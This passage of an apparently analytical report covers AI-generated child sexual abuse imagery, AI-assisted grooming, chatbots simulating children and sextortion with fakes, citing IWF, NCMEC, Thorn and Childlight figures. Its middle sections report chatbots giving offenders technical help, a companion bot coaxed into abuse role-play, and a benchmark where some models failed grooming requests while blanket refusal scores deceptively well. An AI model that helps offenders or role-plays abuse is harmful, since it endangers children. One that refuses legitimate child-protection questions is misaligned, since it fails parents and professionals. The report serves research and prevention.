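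Some children discover the images themselves. In the UK, under-18s can report sexual images of themselves through the confidential service Report Remove, and since 2025 they have been able to say they believe an image is faked. They did so in 397 reports in 2025 and 420 in the first half of 2026, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Analysts found imagery that met the legal definition of CSAM in 221 of the reports from 2025 and 268 of those from 2026.

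Children who report an image as "faked" are saying what they believe, and the word covers AI, nudify tools and ordinary image editing. When analysts confirm such a report, they confirm that the image is illegal, not that AI made it. However, the child is well placed to know that a photograph was never taken, while an analyst who has never met the child usually can't know this. Part of the increase may come from children learning that the service accepts reports of fakes.

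### Survivors of recorded abuse

Collectors of abuse imagery have long searched for more pictures of particular children. In 2023 an analyst at the Internet Watch Foundation said they could now use an AI model of a victim to produce as many new pictures as they wanted. The foundation has since seen fabricated videos of known victims, many of which show worse abuse than the original recordings.

One of these survivors is known publicly as Olivia. Someone she trusted abused her from the age of three to eight, and the recordings have circulated widely. She is now in her twenties, and the IWF has found models, free for anyone to download, that were trained on those recordings. In 2024 its analysts saw one offender share links to models of 128 named victims. In December 2025 they found 202 models in a single dark-web collection, some made to depict identified victims and others child actors, influencers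 or young athletes.

Removing images helps a survivor much less once such models exist. A hotline can have a picture taken down and help platforms recognise copies, but a downloaded model keeps working on a private computer, and each picture it produces is new. The IWF also finds that offenders use AI to sharpen old, blurred recordings, which increases demand for them and brings them back into circulation.

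Counting images does not measure all the harm that survivors describe. One woman, whom the Guardian called Megan, said in 2024 that AI made her abuse feel ongoing more than a decade after it had happened. She particularly feared that altered pictures might make people wrongly believe the abuse had not harmed her. According to Global Child Exploitation Policy, survivors object to legal arguments that separate "real" from "fake" CSAM.

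The best figures on how such images affect survivors predate generative AI, so they don't measure any harm it has added. In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which the IWF cites, nearly 70 per cent of survivors feared that someone who had seen their images would recognise them. This had already happened to 30 per cent. New pictures of a survivor give more people the chance to recognise that person. If the software also keeps a childhood likeness in high resolution, the pictures may not be forgotten as an old recording might be.

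### Pupils and their classmates

Nudify tools have brought this abuse into schools, where the maker and the victim may be in the same class. The best-known early case was in Spain in 2023. According to the IWF, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims, and 11 boys had helped make or share the images. In a Romanian high school, one pupil made fake nudes of 11 classmates.

The same conduct occurred on a far larger scale in South Korea in 2024. Offenders made and circulated thousands of sexual deepfakes through coordinated online groups, and the victims came from more than 200 schools and universities and from the military. Teenagers and people in their twenties made up 92 per cent of the victims, so some of the images showed adults and were not CSAM. More than 80 per cent of those arrested were teenagers. The government responded by making it a crime even to possess or view such images.

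This age profile is very different from what many people picture when they think of child sexual abuse. A teenage boy who makes a fake nude may want to humiliate a girl, impress his friends or satisfy his curiosity. The IWF describes the Romanian case as an attempt to exercise power. According to Fortune, Thorn also finds that some young people do not fully grasp how much harm they cause. The harm is severe. One girl, who was 14 when classmates made fake nudes of her, said she felt the same shame and guilt as she would have over a real photo.

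Girls who have never been targeted are also affected. The Children's Commissioner for England heard from girls who had reduced their presence online to protect themselves, and compared this to girls not walking home alone at night.

Surveys give some idea of how common the problem is among young people, but the answers depend on the question. The IWF cites these British results by age group, without sample sizes or the full questionnaires:

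| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Safer Internet Centre, 2026 | Aged 13–17 | Having seen people their age use AI to make sexual pictures or videos of other people | 12% |
| UK Safer Internet Centre, 2026 | Aged 13–17 | Concern that peers will make sexual AI images of other young people | 61% |
| UK Safer Internet Centre, 2026 | Aged 8–12 | The same concern | 63% |
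| UK Safer Internet Centre, 2026 | Young people | Worry that someone will use AI to make inappropriate images of them | 60% |
| Girlguiding, 2024 | Girls and young women aged 11–21 | Concern that someone will use AI to make fake images of them or impersonate them online | 59% |

Only the first result is about conduct, and it is a count of witnesses. Suppose one boy in a school of 1,000 makes a fake nude and 120 pupils see him make it or show it off. The survey would find 12 per cent in that school, although there was one maker and one victim. At another school, several pupils may have made images that nobody else saw. The figure shows that many teenagers have come across the practice, but not how many have made such images or been victims of them.

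The remaining results measure worry. "Inappropriate" images could include pictures that are embarrassing but not sexual, and the Girlguiding result also covers impersonation. These results still matter, because the Commissioner's findings suggest that fear can affect how girls live even when the risk to each of them is low. The survey by UNICEF, ECPAT and INTERPOL is more useful for estimating the number of victims, because children reported on images of themselves, but its highest national rate, 1 child in 25, does not separate cases involving classmates from those involving strangers.

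### Easier tools and more offenders

Before generative AI, a person who wanted a sexual image of a particular child had to obtain a real one or be good at editing pictures. The first AI tools still required some skill because users had to combine several programs. A single application is now enough, and the IWF reports that some newer models can produce a convincing likeness from one photo. It also reports that nudify services, which once altered only still pictures, can now turn them into sexual videos.

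This widens the pool of offenders in two ways. People who lacked the technical ability can now act on an existing sexual interest in children. Others, including many of the teenagers in the school cases, would never have looked for an offender community or spent weeks learning complicated software, but they can now make an image in a few moments, on impulse and with little time to reconsider.

The evidence that the pool of offenders has grown is weaker than the argument for expecting it to grow. Analysts at the IWF believe more offenders are using AI, but they count files and reports, and one person can be responsible for thousands of files. Stop It Now, a British helpline for people worried about their own sexual behaviour, says the number of callers who told it about viewing or creating AI CSAM doubled in a year. Those callers chose to seek help, and greater publicity about AI may have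 made them more likely to mention it.

Of the callers who said they had accessed AI images, 91 per cent had also seen sexual images of real children made without AI, so for most of them AI had not replaced other CSAM. The figure does not show which they saw first, so it cannot show whether AI drew new people into offending or gave existing offenders more material. Schoolboys who use nudify tools are unlikely to call a helpline of this kind, so the figure also provides little information about them.

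The most elaborate material still takes skill to make. Desmarais describes a few well-known makers who produce long, elaborate videos and a much larger number of people who can make something simple. The two groups call for different responses, because safeguards in ordinary apps and warnings in schools may stop a casual user but will hardly deter someone who has spent months mastering software that runs on a private computer.

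### Sale and exchange

In the dark web discussions the IWF can see, offenders mostly share AI CSAM for status. Members gain a reputation by posting realistic imagery, and one maker received more than 3,000 thanks on a single forum. Members also exchange models and collections of abuse images for training new models. Some discussions about models have drawn tens of thousands of views, although one person may account for many views and not every viewer makes imagery.

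Commercial activity is more common on the open web. The Internet Watch Foundation saw signs of trade as early as 2023, and in 2024 it found offenders selling AI images there in place of photographic CSAM, including through dedicated commercial websites. Others advertise courses in making sexual images of teenagers. Some offenders sell some images and give others away. Hugh Nelson, whom a British court convicted in 2024, did this with abuse images he had made from ordinary photographs of real children.

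By 2025 some sellers no longer had to supply finished pictures. The IWF found subscription services that let customers choose from several AI models of children and generate whatever images they wanted. Some of the models clearly reproduced known victims of abuse. Nudify services look more like ordinary businesses and present themselves as products for adults, but they also earn money from people who use them on children.

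The IWF still finds demand for people who can produce high-quality material, even though free tools let customers make the images themselves. This is presumably because many buyers lack the patience or skill, and subscriptions offer convenience to the rest. The IWF has documented how the trade works through individual examples but has not estimated how many people buy or how much they spend.

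## Language models in grooming and chatbots that simulate children

Language models generate text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. An offender can misuse one without making any image. Some offenders may use a model to write or translate messages to a child, let software carry on the conversation, or use a false identity created with the help of AI. Others role-play the abuse of a child with a chatbot, with no child present. Public reports often call all of this "AI grooming", although the evidence for role-play is far better than the evidence for AI-assisted contact with real children. A chatbot that behaves sexually towards a child, with no offender involved, is a product safety failure and only borders on this subject.

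### Help with messages to a child

Grooming consists largely of conversation, and language models write fluently and translate in seconds. A model could help an offender reach children whose language the offender doesn't speak, or write to more children in the same time.

It is less clear how much this would add to what offenders already have. Childlight found child abuse guidance materials, often called "paedophile manuals", circulating on file-sharing networks in at least 61 countries, so written advice was available without AI. ECPAT notes that many offenders do not first build trust. For them, speed and translation would presumably matter more than well-written messages.

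Much of what developers and hotlines have published about this use consists of warnings. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), a set of policy proposals, warns that offenders can use AI to "scale grooming activity" across platforms and countries, but gives no case or figure. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says the company's rules ban grooming, but none of the misuse it lists from its staff's observations involves a message to a child. Users uploaded CSAM and asked for descriptions of it, tried to draw the model into sexual role-play, or asked for stories that sexualised children.

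That is only weak evidence that AI-assisted grooming is rare. OpenAI can see what a user asks ChatGPT, but the conversation with the child takes place on another company's service. A request to translate a friendly message may contain nothing suspicious. The company that runs the messaging service may see the messages but not how the sender wrote them.

There is better evidence that offenders use chatbots for other purposes. IWF analysts found dark-web forum members discussing how mainstream chatbots had given them technical help with image-generating software. The IWF also reports that some services that simulate children have given users guidance on grooming, though it does not say how often this happened or whether anyone acted on the guidance.

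Police can best document such cases, because a seized phone or computer may contain both the suspect's chatbot history and the messages the child received. Either one alone is much weaker evidence, since a chatbot history may show an intention that the suspect never carried out, and a fluent message in a foreign language could come from an ordinary translation program or a speaker of the language.

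### Automated conversations and false identities

Fraud offers the closest documented parallel to automated grooming. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam network that combined manual use of ChatGPT with an automated chatbot to trap its targets. OpenAI calls the combination unusual, which suggests that such automation was not yet routine even among the scammers it had investigated. False identities seem more common. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that accounts OpenAI banned had posed as a dating agency, law firms and American officials, among others.

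These cases show that criminals can automate a deceptive conversation, but not that people who groom children do so. Fraudsters, and gangs that blackmail teenagers for money, gain from every additional conversation that needs no human effort. Someone with a sexual interest in a child may want to have the conversation personally, and would then have less reason to automate it.

The IWF warns that offenders may use synthetic pictures and voices to pass as a child's peers. It gives no example of an offender who did this to gain a child's trust, although the same passage describes several cases in which blackmailers or others altered a child's own pictures. The warning is plausible, since the tools exist and offenders pretended to be teenagers long before generative AI. That history also makes the use of AI hard to prove, because a fake profile could show a stolen photograph of a real teenager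 or an AI-generated picture, and the child has little chance of telling which.

### How models respond to grooming requests

Laboratory studies test whether models refuse requests for help with grooming. *LLM Safety for Children* (Rath, Shrawgi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Prosser and Edwards tested several commercial and open models in 2024 and found all of them severely vulnerable. It also criticises earlier studies in the field for relying on simplistic, template-based requests. The 2024 result is now mainly of historical interest, because developers have replaced their models several times since.

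A larger test followed in June 2026, when *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) put 500 requests to seven models. Four of the twelve request categories concern children who use a chatbot themselves, and the other eight concern people who want to use one against a child, for example to groom, deceive or track the child. The researchers generated the requests with language models, then a clinical psychologist and a practitioner from a children's advocacy centre checked whether those in their own fields were realistic. None of the requests asked for CSAM.

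Three language models graded each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (would clearly help an offender). The researchers took a weighted average of the three grades and counted any answer that scored 1.7 or more as a failure. They ran the whole test three times and averaged the results.

Overall failure rates ranged from 2.3 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 58.0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Kimi K2 each failed on more than 30 per cent of the requests. These totals also cover matters such as a child's emotional dependence on a chatbot, so they do not measure how often the models refuse grooming requests. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 failed much less often overall than GPT-5.4 but still failed on 47 per cent of the requests in the online grooming and child exploitation category. Claude Fable 5 had almost no failures in several of the categories concerning misuse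 against children.

The 47 per cent figure is uncertain by roughly 15 percentage points either way if the categories are about equal in size, because each would then have only around 42 requests. The pass mark is also strict. An answer with an average score of 2 counts as a failure just as one with a score of 5 does, so the rate measures how often a model failed, not how much help it gave. Many failures were serious, however. In a separate category for grooming and predation, more than half of the failures consisted of material that an offender could use, such as a script.

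All three graders were also among the models tested, and a language model may favour answers that resemble its own. Claude Opus 4.6 determined 70 per cent of each score, and Anthropic's models did well, but GPT-5.4 determined another 25 per cent and still came last. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues compared the automated verdicts with those of parents and found that they agreed about as often as two parents agreed with each other, which was in 78 per cent of cases. The grading is therefore reasonable by human standards, though people often disagree about borderline answers.

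A program that refused every request in CAREBench passed 99.9 per cent of the time, so a model could achieve a low failure rate by turning away the parents, teachers and social workers who need to understand grooming to prevent it. The benchmark contains only requests that a model ought to decline or redirect, so it cannot show whether Claude Fable 5 distinguishes these from legitimate requests or is merely cautious.

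All the requests were single messages in English. Grooming usually takes many messages, and an offender may ask for help with one harmless-looking message at a time. Models could do considerably worse in such conversations. The test is still useful to regulators because it shows that models of the same generation differ enormously and that a high failure rate is avoidable. It does not show how often offenders make such requests, since the researchers did not use records of real conversations.

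### Role-play with simulated children

The evidence for role-play is stronger because researchers and analysts can visit the services and see what they offer. The IWF's *‘Disturbing’ AI-generated child sexual abuse images found on hidden chatbot website* (2025) reported the first AI CSAM its analysts had linked to chatbots. They found it on a single site on the open web, which accounted for all 17 reports between 1 June and 7 August 2025, according to Hardy's *AI chatbots and child sexual abuse* (2025). The site let users simulate sexual scenarios with child characters, some of whom appeared as young as seven.

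Ninety-four per cent of the images were in category C, the least severe British grade, and most showed girls who appeared to be 11 to 13. Some images illustrated the characters users could choose from, and others appeared behind the chat window. The IWF's legal remit does not allow it to test whether the chatbots had generated the images. The site's operator or its users might have made them with other software. Analysts have since found chatbot pages on the open web with illegal images of confirmed victims of abuse, so some of these services also harm real survivors.

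The 17 reports measure illegal pictures on one website, not how many people role-play abuse in words, which is outside the IWF's remit.

*Character Flaws* (López G., Siegel and McAweeney, 2025), a report from Graphika, a research company that studies online communities, found more than 10,000 chatbots labelled as sexualised minors. This is much better evidence of scale than the IWF's count, but it counts characters rather than the people who create or use them. One person can create hundreds of characters, and a character may have thousands of users or none. The labels also do not show what any user wrote or whether the model behind the character complied.

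A character's age alone is poor evidence of abuse. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) examined characters on Character.AI, a popular role-play platform, and reported that 21 per cent of a sample of popular characters and 28 per cent of a general sample included someone aged 13 to 17. Only 16 per cent of descriptions in the general sample stated an age, so these percentages presumably refer only to descriptions that did. Teenage characters would then make up around 5 per cent of either sample. The platform has since restricted access for younger users, but it admitted teenagers when the researchers collected their data, and many of its users appear to have been young. It is not unusual for a 15-year-old to invent a character of the same age for a school story.

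OpenAI, which can see what its users write, reported in 2025 that some had tried to draw ChatGPT into sexual role-play about children and had uploaded CSAM as part of the story. Others asked only for text. OpenAI says it detects and blocks such attempts and bans the accounts, but it does not say how many attempts there were or how many it missed.

Testers at Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, got a companion chatbot to role-play the sexual abuse of underage boys, according to the IWF. This shows that a safeguard can fail, but a single successful test doesn't establish how often that happens.

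The IWF worries that such services make sexual interest in children seem normal and give offenders an outlet for it, but it does not measure any effect on users. A user who role-plays abuse may also be grooming a child elsewhere, and police have good reason to look into that. But the role-play itself is not contact with a child, and counting it as grooming would overstate the evidence for AI-assisted contact.

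### NCMEC's 3,000 reports

NCMEC's figures combine these two kinds of conduct, and it does not publish separate numbers for them. In 2025 it received about 3,000 reports of other AI-related exploitation, a category for reports that did not fit its categories for AI images and training data. In March 2026 NCMEC gave "chat-based grooming or abuse" as an example of what the category contained, and its later page uses the label "chat-based exploitation". Either description could cover both an adult who used a chatbot to write to a child and an adult who only role-played with a chatbot.

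NCMEC's count probably misses a lot of role-play. OpenAI says it reports accounts that engage in sexual role-play or stories about minors to NCMEC when apparent CSAM is involved. Under that policy, a user who wrote only text could lose their account without appearing in NCMEC's figures. Other developers may use different criteria, so the total partly reflects their reporting policies.

Reports from chatbot companies can also be hard to use. NCMEC names 12 companies that each sent at least 100 reports in 2025, with more than half of each company's reports lacking enough information to work out where the offence had occurred. The list includes Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, and X.AI, which makes the Grok chatbot. NCMEC saw significant improvement from X.AI in early 2026. NCMEC does not say how many of either company's reports concerned chats.

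### Grooming as a whole

Grooming with or without AI is far more common in NCMEC's data. The CyberTipline received 1.4 million reports of online enticement in 2025, up 156 per cent from 2024 according to NCMEC's first summary and 158 per cent according to its later annual report. Either increase implies about 550,000 reports in 2024.

AI may not explain the increase, because the law had also changed. The REPORT Act, which the United States enacted in 2024, requires online companies to report enticement and child sex trafficking in the same way as CSAM. Before that, reporting either offence was voluntary. The first full year under the new rules was 2025, and NCMEC says they affected the growth in both categories.

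The trafficking figures show how strong this effect can be. Companies sent 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC calls the rise a direct result of the Act and says the new figures give a more realistic picture of trafficking online. It does not conclude that trafficking itself grew twelvefold. The rise in enticement reports may also partly reflect the law, but nobody has published an estimate of how much. A few large companies can also shift the totals, since five sent more than three-quarters of all CyberTipline reports in 2025.

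Enticement also covers very different kinds of conduct. More than 80,000 of the reports concerned sextortion, and in more than 800 an offender had travelled to meet a child. More than 3,000 concerned sadistic online exploitation, in which violent groups or individuals push children to harm themselves or others. This figure is unrelated to the 3,000 AI-related reports.

Surveys capture experiences that nobody reported. In May 2026 Childlight combined representative surveys from many countries and estimated that 26.6 per cent of respondents had experienced online solicitation before turning 18. The table gives its estimates with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

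| Respondents | Solicited in the past year | Solicited before age 18 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.7% (5.7–7.8) | 26.6% (18.9–36.1) |
| Girls and women | 7.4% (5.7–9.5) | 38.6% (25.8–53.1) |
| Boys and men | 5.3% (4.3–6.7) | 19.0% (11.6–29.5) |

Childlight's definition of solicitation is much broader than grooming. It includes any unwanted or pressured sexual interaction online, from a single crude question to a long sexual conversation, and the sender may be another child. Some surveys counted sexual messages sent to many people at once, and most surveys did not ask who the sender was. The 26.6 per cent figure therefore does not measure the share of children whom an adult has tried to groom.

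The estimate also varies by region, from 12.9 per cent in North America to 37.4 per cent in Western Europe. Childlight suggests that differences in internet access, the platforms children use and their willingness to disclose may explain part of the gaps. The figure for solicitation before 18 is based on surveys in only 18 countries, while the past-year figure draws on 43. It is not evidence of a rise since Childlight's 2024 index, because the institute has changed its statistical method and warns that the change alone can make lifetime figures look higher.

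### Why AI's share remains unknown

NCMEC's 3,000 AI-related reports are equal to about 0.2 per cent of its 1.4 million enticement reports, but this ratio does not measure AI's share of grooming. The true share would be smaller if some of the 3,000 reports concern role-play with no child involved, as they may. Many offenders may also have used a language model without the reporting company knowing, which would make the share larger. NCMEC's March summary also listed more than 133,000 reports with some connection to AI but too little information to show how anyone used it, and any number of those could concern grooming.

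If 2 per cent of the enticement reports involved messages written with AI, that would be 28,000 reports, more than nine times NCMEC's residual group, and almost all of them could look like ordinary enticement. The child and the platform that reports the message see only the message itself. Tools that detect grooming messages do not help, because they check for signs of grooming and not for how the sender wrote the text.

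Childlight's estimate cannot fill the gap. The surveys behind it date from 2006 to 2024, and Childlight notes that nationally representative surveys have not yet covered abuse committed with AI. Adults recalling their childhood are mostly describing years before chatbots were widely available. A new survey could ask children whether someone had used AI to write to them, but few could answer reliably.

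Police could better estimate how often groomers use language models by examining a random sample of devices from grooming investigations and recording whether the suspect had used one, and for what. The sample would leave out offenders who are never caught, and some suspects would have deleted their history. It would still give the share of investigated cases with evidence of language model use, which neither the CyberTipline nor the surveys can provide.

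## Sextortion with fabricated images

Sextortion is older than generative AI, but blackmailers can now use a realistic fake to threaten a child who has never sent anyone an intimate picture. A fake is far more frightening than the bluffs blackmailers could always make without a real picture, because the child can see it and other people may believe it.

### Money, images and sexual acts

Some blackmailers want money, while others want more sexual images, a meeting or sexual acts on camera. According to the IWF's *Sexually Coerced Extortion*, gangs that want money particularly target boys, and demands for more explicit images appear in cases involving older teenage girls. The two motives can overlap, since some offenders sell the images they extort.

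Victims' own accounts show the same tendency, though less sharply. Thorn's *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025) surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 in autumn 2024. Of these, 285 said that, before they turned 18, someone had threatened to share a real or fake sexual image of them. The table shows what the blackmailers wanted. Victims could give more than one answer.

| Demand | Boys and men (105) | Girls and women (161) |
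|---|---|---|
| Money | 36% | 13% |
| More sexual images of the victim | 29% | 43% |
| A meeting in person | 24% | 39% |
| Staying in or returning to a relationship | 23% | 21% |
| Sexual activity online | 18% | 21% |

About a third of the victims knew the blackmailer in person, usually as a current or former partner or someone from school. Demands for money were more common when the victim knew the blackmailer only online. NCMEC has seen strangers use AI-generated images in sextortion.

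Boys sent 98 per cent of the sextortion reports that analysts confirmed through the British service Report Remove in 2025, according to the IWF's *Analysis of Report Remove*. Among the 13- to 17-year-olds in Thorn's survey, however, 19 per cent of boys and 21 per cent of girls said they had been victims. Report Remove depends on children coming forward, and boys use it more than girls do. The IWF sees far more girls in the material that the public reports or its analysts find, where a picture may show no sign that blackmail was behind it. The 98 per cent figure therefore reflects who asks this service for help, and would be a poor guide to which children need protection.

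### How much of it involves AI

Report Remove received 1,894 reports in 2025, and in 397 of them, or 21 per cent, the child believed that at least some of the imagery was fake. This is a share of all reports, including many with no sign of blackmail, so it does not mean that a fifth of sextortion involves fakes. (By coincidence, the IWF also acted on 397 sextortion reports that year across all its channels.)

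Analysts confirmed illegal imagery in 1,175 of the reports. Of these, 394 showed signs of sextortion and 221 included imagery that the child called fake, but the IWF does not say how many reports fell into both groups. The overlap could be anywhere from zero to 221 reports, or up to 56 per cent of the 394 with signs of sextortion. If imagery called fake were equally common in reports with and without sextortion, the overlap would be about 74 reports, or 19 per cent of the 394.

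Even the figure of 394 is too low as a count of blackmail, because analysts apply the label only if the child mentions blackmail or the imagery reveals it. The IWF also says that nine children a week reported extortion to the service in 2025, or around 470 over the year. The higher figure presumably includes reports in which analysts found no illegal image.

According to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), reports of suspected fakes to the service had passed their 2025 total by the end of June 2026, and sextortion reports had passed theirs by October. The IWF thinks its work with police and schools probably contributed to the increase in reports in 2025. Greater awareness could raise both counts without any change in offending, so these increases do not show that AI is driving the rise in blackmail.

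Thorn comes closer to an answer because it asked victims how the blackmailer had obtained the picture. Of the 285 victims, 13 per cent said someone had used AI to make a fake nude of them, with sampling error giving a range of roughly 9 to 17 per cent. A larger group, 23 per cent, said the blackmailer had used a picture of somebody else and claimed it was them, so children who had never sent a picture also faced such threats without AI. Victims could choose both answers, so between 23 and 36 per cent reported at least one of these deceptions.

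The 13 per cent is the best available estimate of AI's share, but it comes from one country in 2024. Some respondents described events from several years earlier, when the tools were worse and harder to use, so the share among new cases may well be higher. Victims can also be wrong about how someone made a picture, and 10 per cent did not know how the blackmailer had obtained it. A child who never saw the picture may be unable to say whether it was real, fake or nonexistent.

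NCMEC's figures cannot fill the gap, because its breakdown of AI-related reports has no category for sextortion.

It is also unclear how many children these percentages apply to. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 9 to 17 at the end of 2025 and found that 4 per cent had experienced sextortion. Among those aged 13 to 17, the figure was 6 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in a survey a year earlier. Thorn suggests that its surveys may vary partly because of differences in age, question order and respondents' guesses about the blackmailer's motives, but age cannot explain the gap between the two figures for 13- to 17-year-olds. If 13 per cent of cases in both surveys involved AI fakes, the fakes would have affected about 26 in every 1,000 teenagers in the earlier survey and 8 in the later one.

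### Advice, disclosure and proof

In Thorn's 2024 survey, 44 per cent of victims had knowingly shared an image that someone later used to threaten them, so "don't send nudes" remains sensible advice. Another 52 per cent had not knowingly shared the image used against them. Most of these cannot have been victims of AI fakes, because such victims made up only 13 per cent of the total. Blackmailers also use genuine pictures that they recorded secretly or obtained from other people.

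Advice that covers only sending sexual pictures can give children a false sense of safety. One 13-year-old boy told Thorn that nobody could threaten him because he had never taken such a picture. ConnectSafely's *Sextortion Prevention for Teens* repeats Thorn's warning that a child can become a victim without having shared an image. In American police training, NCJTC's *The Urgent State of Sextortion* (2026) also includes real, stolen and AI-generated images in its definition of sextortion. Children need to hear about this risk, and where to get help, before it happens to them.

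They also need to know what usually follows a threat. In Thorn's 2024 survey, 17 per cent of victims knew that the blackmailer had carried out a threat of some kind. Twelve per cent knew that their images or information had been shared, though ConnectSafely mistakenly gives this figure as 17 per cent. The figure was 24 per cent among victims who knew the blackmailer in person and 6 per cent among those who knew them only online. Some images may have circulated without the victim finding out. Still, adults can truthfully tell a child threatened by someone they know only online that most victims in that position knew of no such sharing.

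Only 23 per cent of victims told their parents about the threat, and 16 per cent told nobody and made no report online. Thorn's *2025 youth perspectives on online safety* found that fear of shame and judgment had grown as a reason for silence, and that one in three young people blamed victims whose nude images had leaked. The usual excuse for that blame does not apply when the picture is fabricated, because the child did nothing. This could make it easier to tell a parent, or harder if the child expects the parent to believe the picture. Thorn breaks its figures on help-seeking down by the victim's sex, age and relationship to the blackmailer but not by whether the image was fake, so they do not show which effect is stronger.

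It is hard for a child to prove that a convincing image is fake, but the child doesn't have to prove it to have the image removed. British law treats a realistic fake like a photograph, and NCMEC's removal service accepts both real and AI-generated images. In a blackmail investigation, the messages containing the threat are likely to matter more than the origin of the picture. Yet 22 per cent of the victims in Thorn's survey deleted an app in response, and some of them may have lost those messages as a result.

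The spread of fakes may also help some victims. Once people know that such pictures are easy to make, a child can plausibly deny a genuine one, which weakens the blackmailer's threat. But adults may also become too quick to dismiss a picture as fake when it records real abuse.

### How removal services work

Young people can ask online platforms to block a sexual image of them without sending it to each platform. The services use a hash, a short digital fingerprint computed from the image. In the UK, Report Remove works like this:

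1. The child signs in to an account with Childline, a counselling service run by the children's charity NSPCC, without having to reveal their identity.
2. The child gives their age and sex and submits web addresses or up to 50 images and videos. They can also explain what happened.
3. An IWF analyst checks the material against UK law. If it is illegal, the IWF makes a hash and shares it with its member companies, and asks for any copies online to be taken down.
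4. Companies that use the hashes can recognise the image and block it when someone tries to upload it. The child receives updates by email and can talk to a Childline counsellor.

NCMEC's service, Take It Down, is for images that show someone under 18. The child chooses the picture on their own phone or computer, and the device computes the hash there. Only the hash goes to NCMEC, which passes it to participating platforms. The picture itself stays on the device, which may reassure a child who cannot bear the thought of a stranger looking at it. The disadvantage is that no analyst checks the picture before the hash goes out. (A US law, the Take It Down Act, shares the service's name.)

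Both services can act before an image appears online, which helps a child who is being threatened. But Report Remove blocks only illegal material, and a legal image can still be humiliating enough for blackmail. In 2025 analysts took no action on 719 of the 1,894 reports, including 176 of the 397 in which the child suspected a fake.

A hash also has no effect on a platform that does not check for it. In November 2026 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, extended its hash-matching rules to more sites, including pornography services, according to the IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*. When private messages are end-to-end encrypted, the company cannot check pictures on its servers because only the sender's and recipient's devices can read the messages. The IWF's *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse Imagery in E2EE Environments* argues for checking images before they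 are sent.

Hash-based removal has two more weaknesses when the images are fabricated. A child who has only heard that a fake exists has no file to submit, and, as with new pictures of known survivors, a hash of one fake does not block the next. Removal still keeps known copies from spreading, but the child cannot be sure that the blackmailer has no images left.

### Blocking nudity on the phone

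British campaigners want phones to prevent many of these images from being taken or sent. The software would run on the child's phone, estimate whether a picture contains nudity, and warn the child, blur the picture or block it. The IWF supports the idea in *On-device nudity detection has ‘powerful role to play’*, and the NSPCC's *MPs demand action from Big Tech* (2026) reports that parliamentarians have urged Apple and Google to introduce it on children's phones.

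An IWF representative quoted in Newswav's *Record number of children reporting online sextortion in UK, data reveals* said such tools could stop children who had been groomed or coerced from sending images. This is a good argument for using them against sextortion that involves genuine pictures. A blocker might have interrupted many of the 44 per cent of cases in which Thorn's respondents had knowingly shared an image, and perhaps some secret recordings of video calls if it also covered live video. It could not have prevented the fakes, because a blackmailer can make those on another device from an ordinary clothed photo. If genuine pictures became harder to get, blackmailers would have more reason to fabricate images.

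Blocking incoming pictures would help a little more, because classmates' phones could block a fake nude as readily as a real one, which would slow its spread around a school. The phones of parents and other adults would still show it.

One serious objection is that the software will wrongly flag some medical photos, family pictures at the beach and sex education material. If it wrongly flagged one harmless picture in 1,000, a teenager who handles 5,000 pictures a year would see five mistaken warnings a year, which is tolerable. But if the phones of a million such teenagers reported every flag to the authorities, they would send five million false reports a year. A blocker that only warns or blurs is therefore much easier to defend than one that reports.

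A phone can check a picture without anyone else seeing it. But privacy advocates have reason to worry that once a government has required the software, it could demand that phones report matches or search for other content. Alerts to parents carry a different risk, because they could reveal a teenager's sexuality to a hostile family. In Thorn's 2024 survey, 38 per cent of LGBTQ+ respondents had experienced sextortion, compared with 21 per cent of others.

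The block also requires a way to establish that the phone's user is a child. In Thorn's 2025 survey, 47 per cent of minors had used a platform before reaching its minimum age, and 63 per cent of those had lied about their age. Stricter checks would require adults to prove their age as well. Applying the block only to younger children would make it less intrusive but would miss the group that reports most sextortion, since Report Remove's main users are 14 to 17. The IWF (2026) makes a similar point about age limits that stop at 16.

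A block that is on by default for under-18s, runs entirely on the phone and sends no reports would answer the most serious of these objections, but it would still require a way to check age. It would be a reasonable measure against sextortion in general, though weak against fabricated images. The IWF could help test this by publishing how many sextortion reports involve suspected fakes. If blocking works, reports with genuine pictures should fall relative to those with fakes.

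## Whether imagery of no real child does harm

People often react to AI CSAM with disgust, then think that it might at least spare real children. Sheepshanks, who researches AI CSAM, had come across this idea thousands of times by 2024 and named it the "substitute hypothesis" in The Critic. The philosophers Moen and Sterri made a more careful case in 2018, before modern image generators existed. They argued that computer-generated imagery may not be inherently harmful if it involves no real child, and that in some cases it might keep people from abusing children.

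Applied to AI CSAM, the argument has three premises: making the imagery involves no child, using it does not make anyone more likely to abuse a child, and people use it in place of recordings of real abuse. The claim that the imagery protects children needs the third premise, but the weaker claim that it is harmless does not. The protective claim could in principle hold even if using the imagery slightly increased the risk of abuse, provided it replaced enough use of real recordings.

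### Whether making it involves a child

Much AI CSAM depicts real children, such as a classmate, a relative or a survivor whose old images offenders have reused. Viewers of AI CSAM seldom seem to avoid such material. Soloveva's *CSAM Perpetrator Research Report* presents a survey of people searching for CSAM on the dark web. Of those who viewed AI CSAM, 77 per cent said they had viewed completely generated material, 64 per cent altered images of real children, and 64 per cent material derived from existing CSAM. At most 36 per cent can have viewed only completely generated imagery. Even that may be too high, since three in five respondents could not tell AI imagery from photographs.

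An image described as "completely generated" may still come from a model that learned from recorded abuse, as Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff discuss in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. A researcher found in 2023 that a widely used public dataset of five billion captioned images contained links to CSAM, and developers had trained early versions of a popular image generator on data that included at least some of it. The dataset's maintainers have since updated it, but older models remain in circulation.

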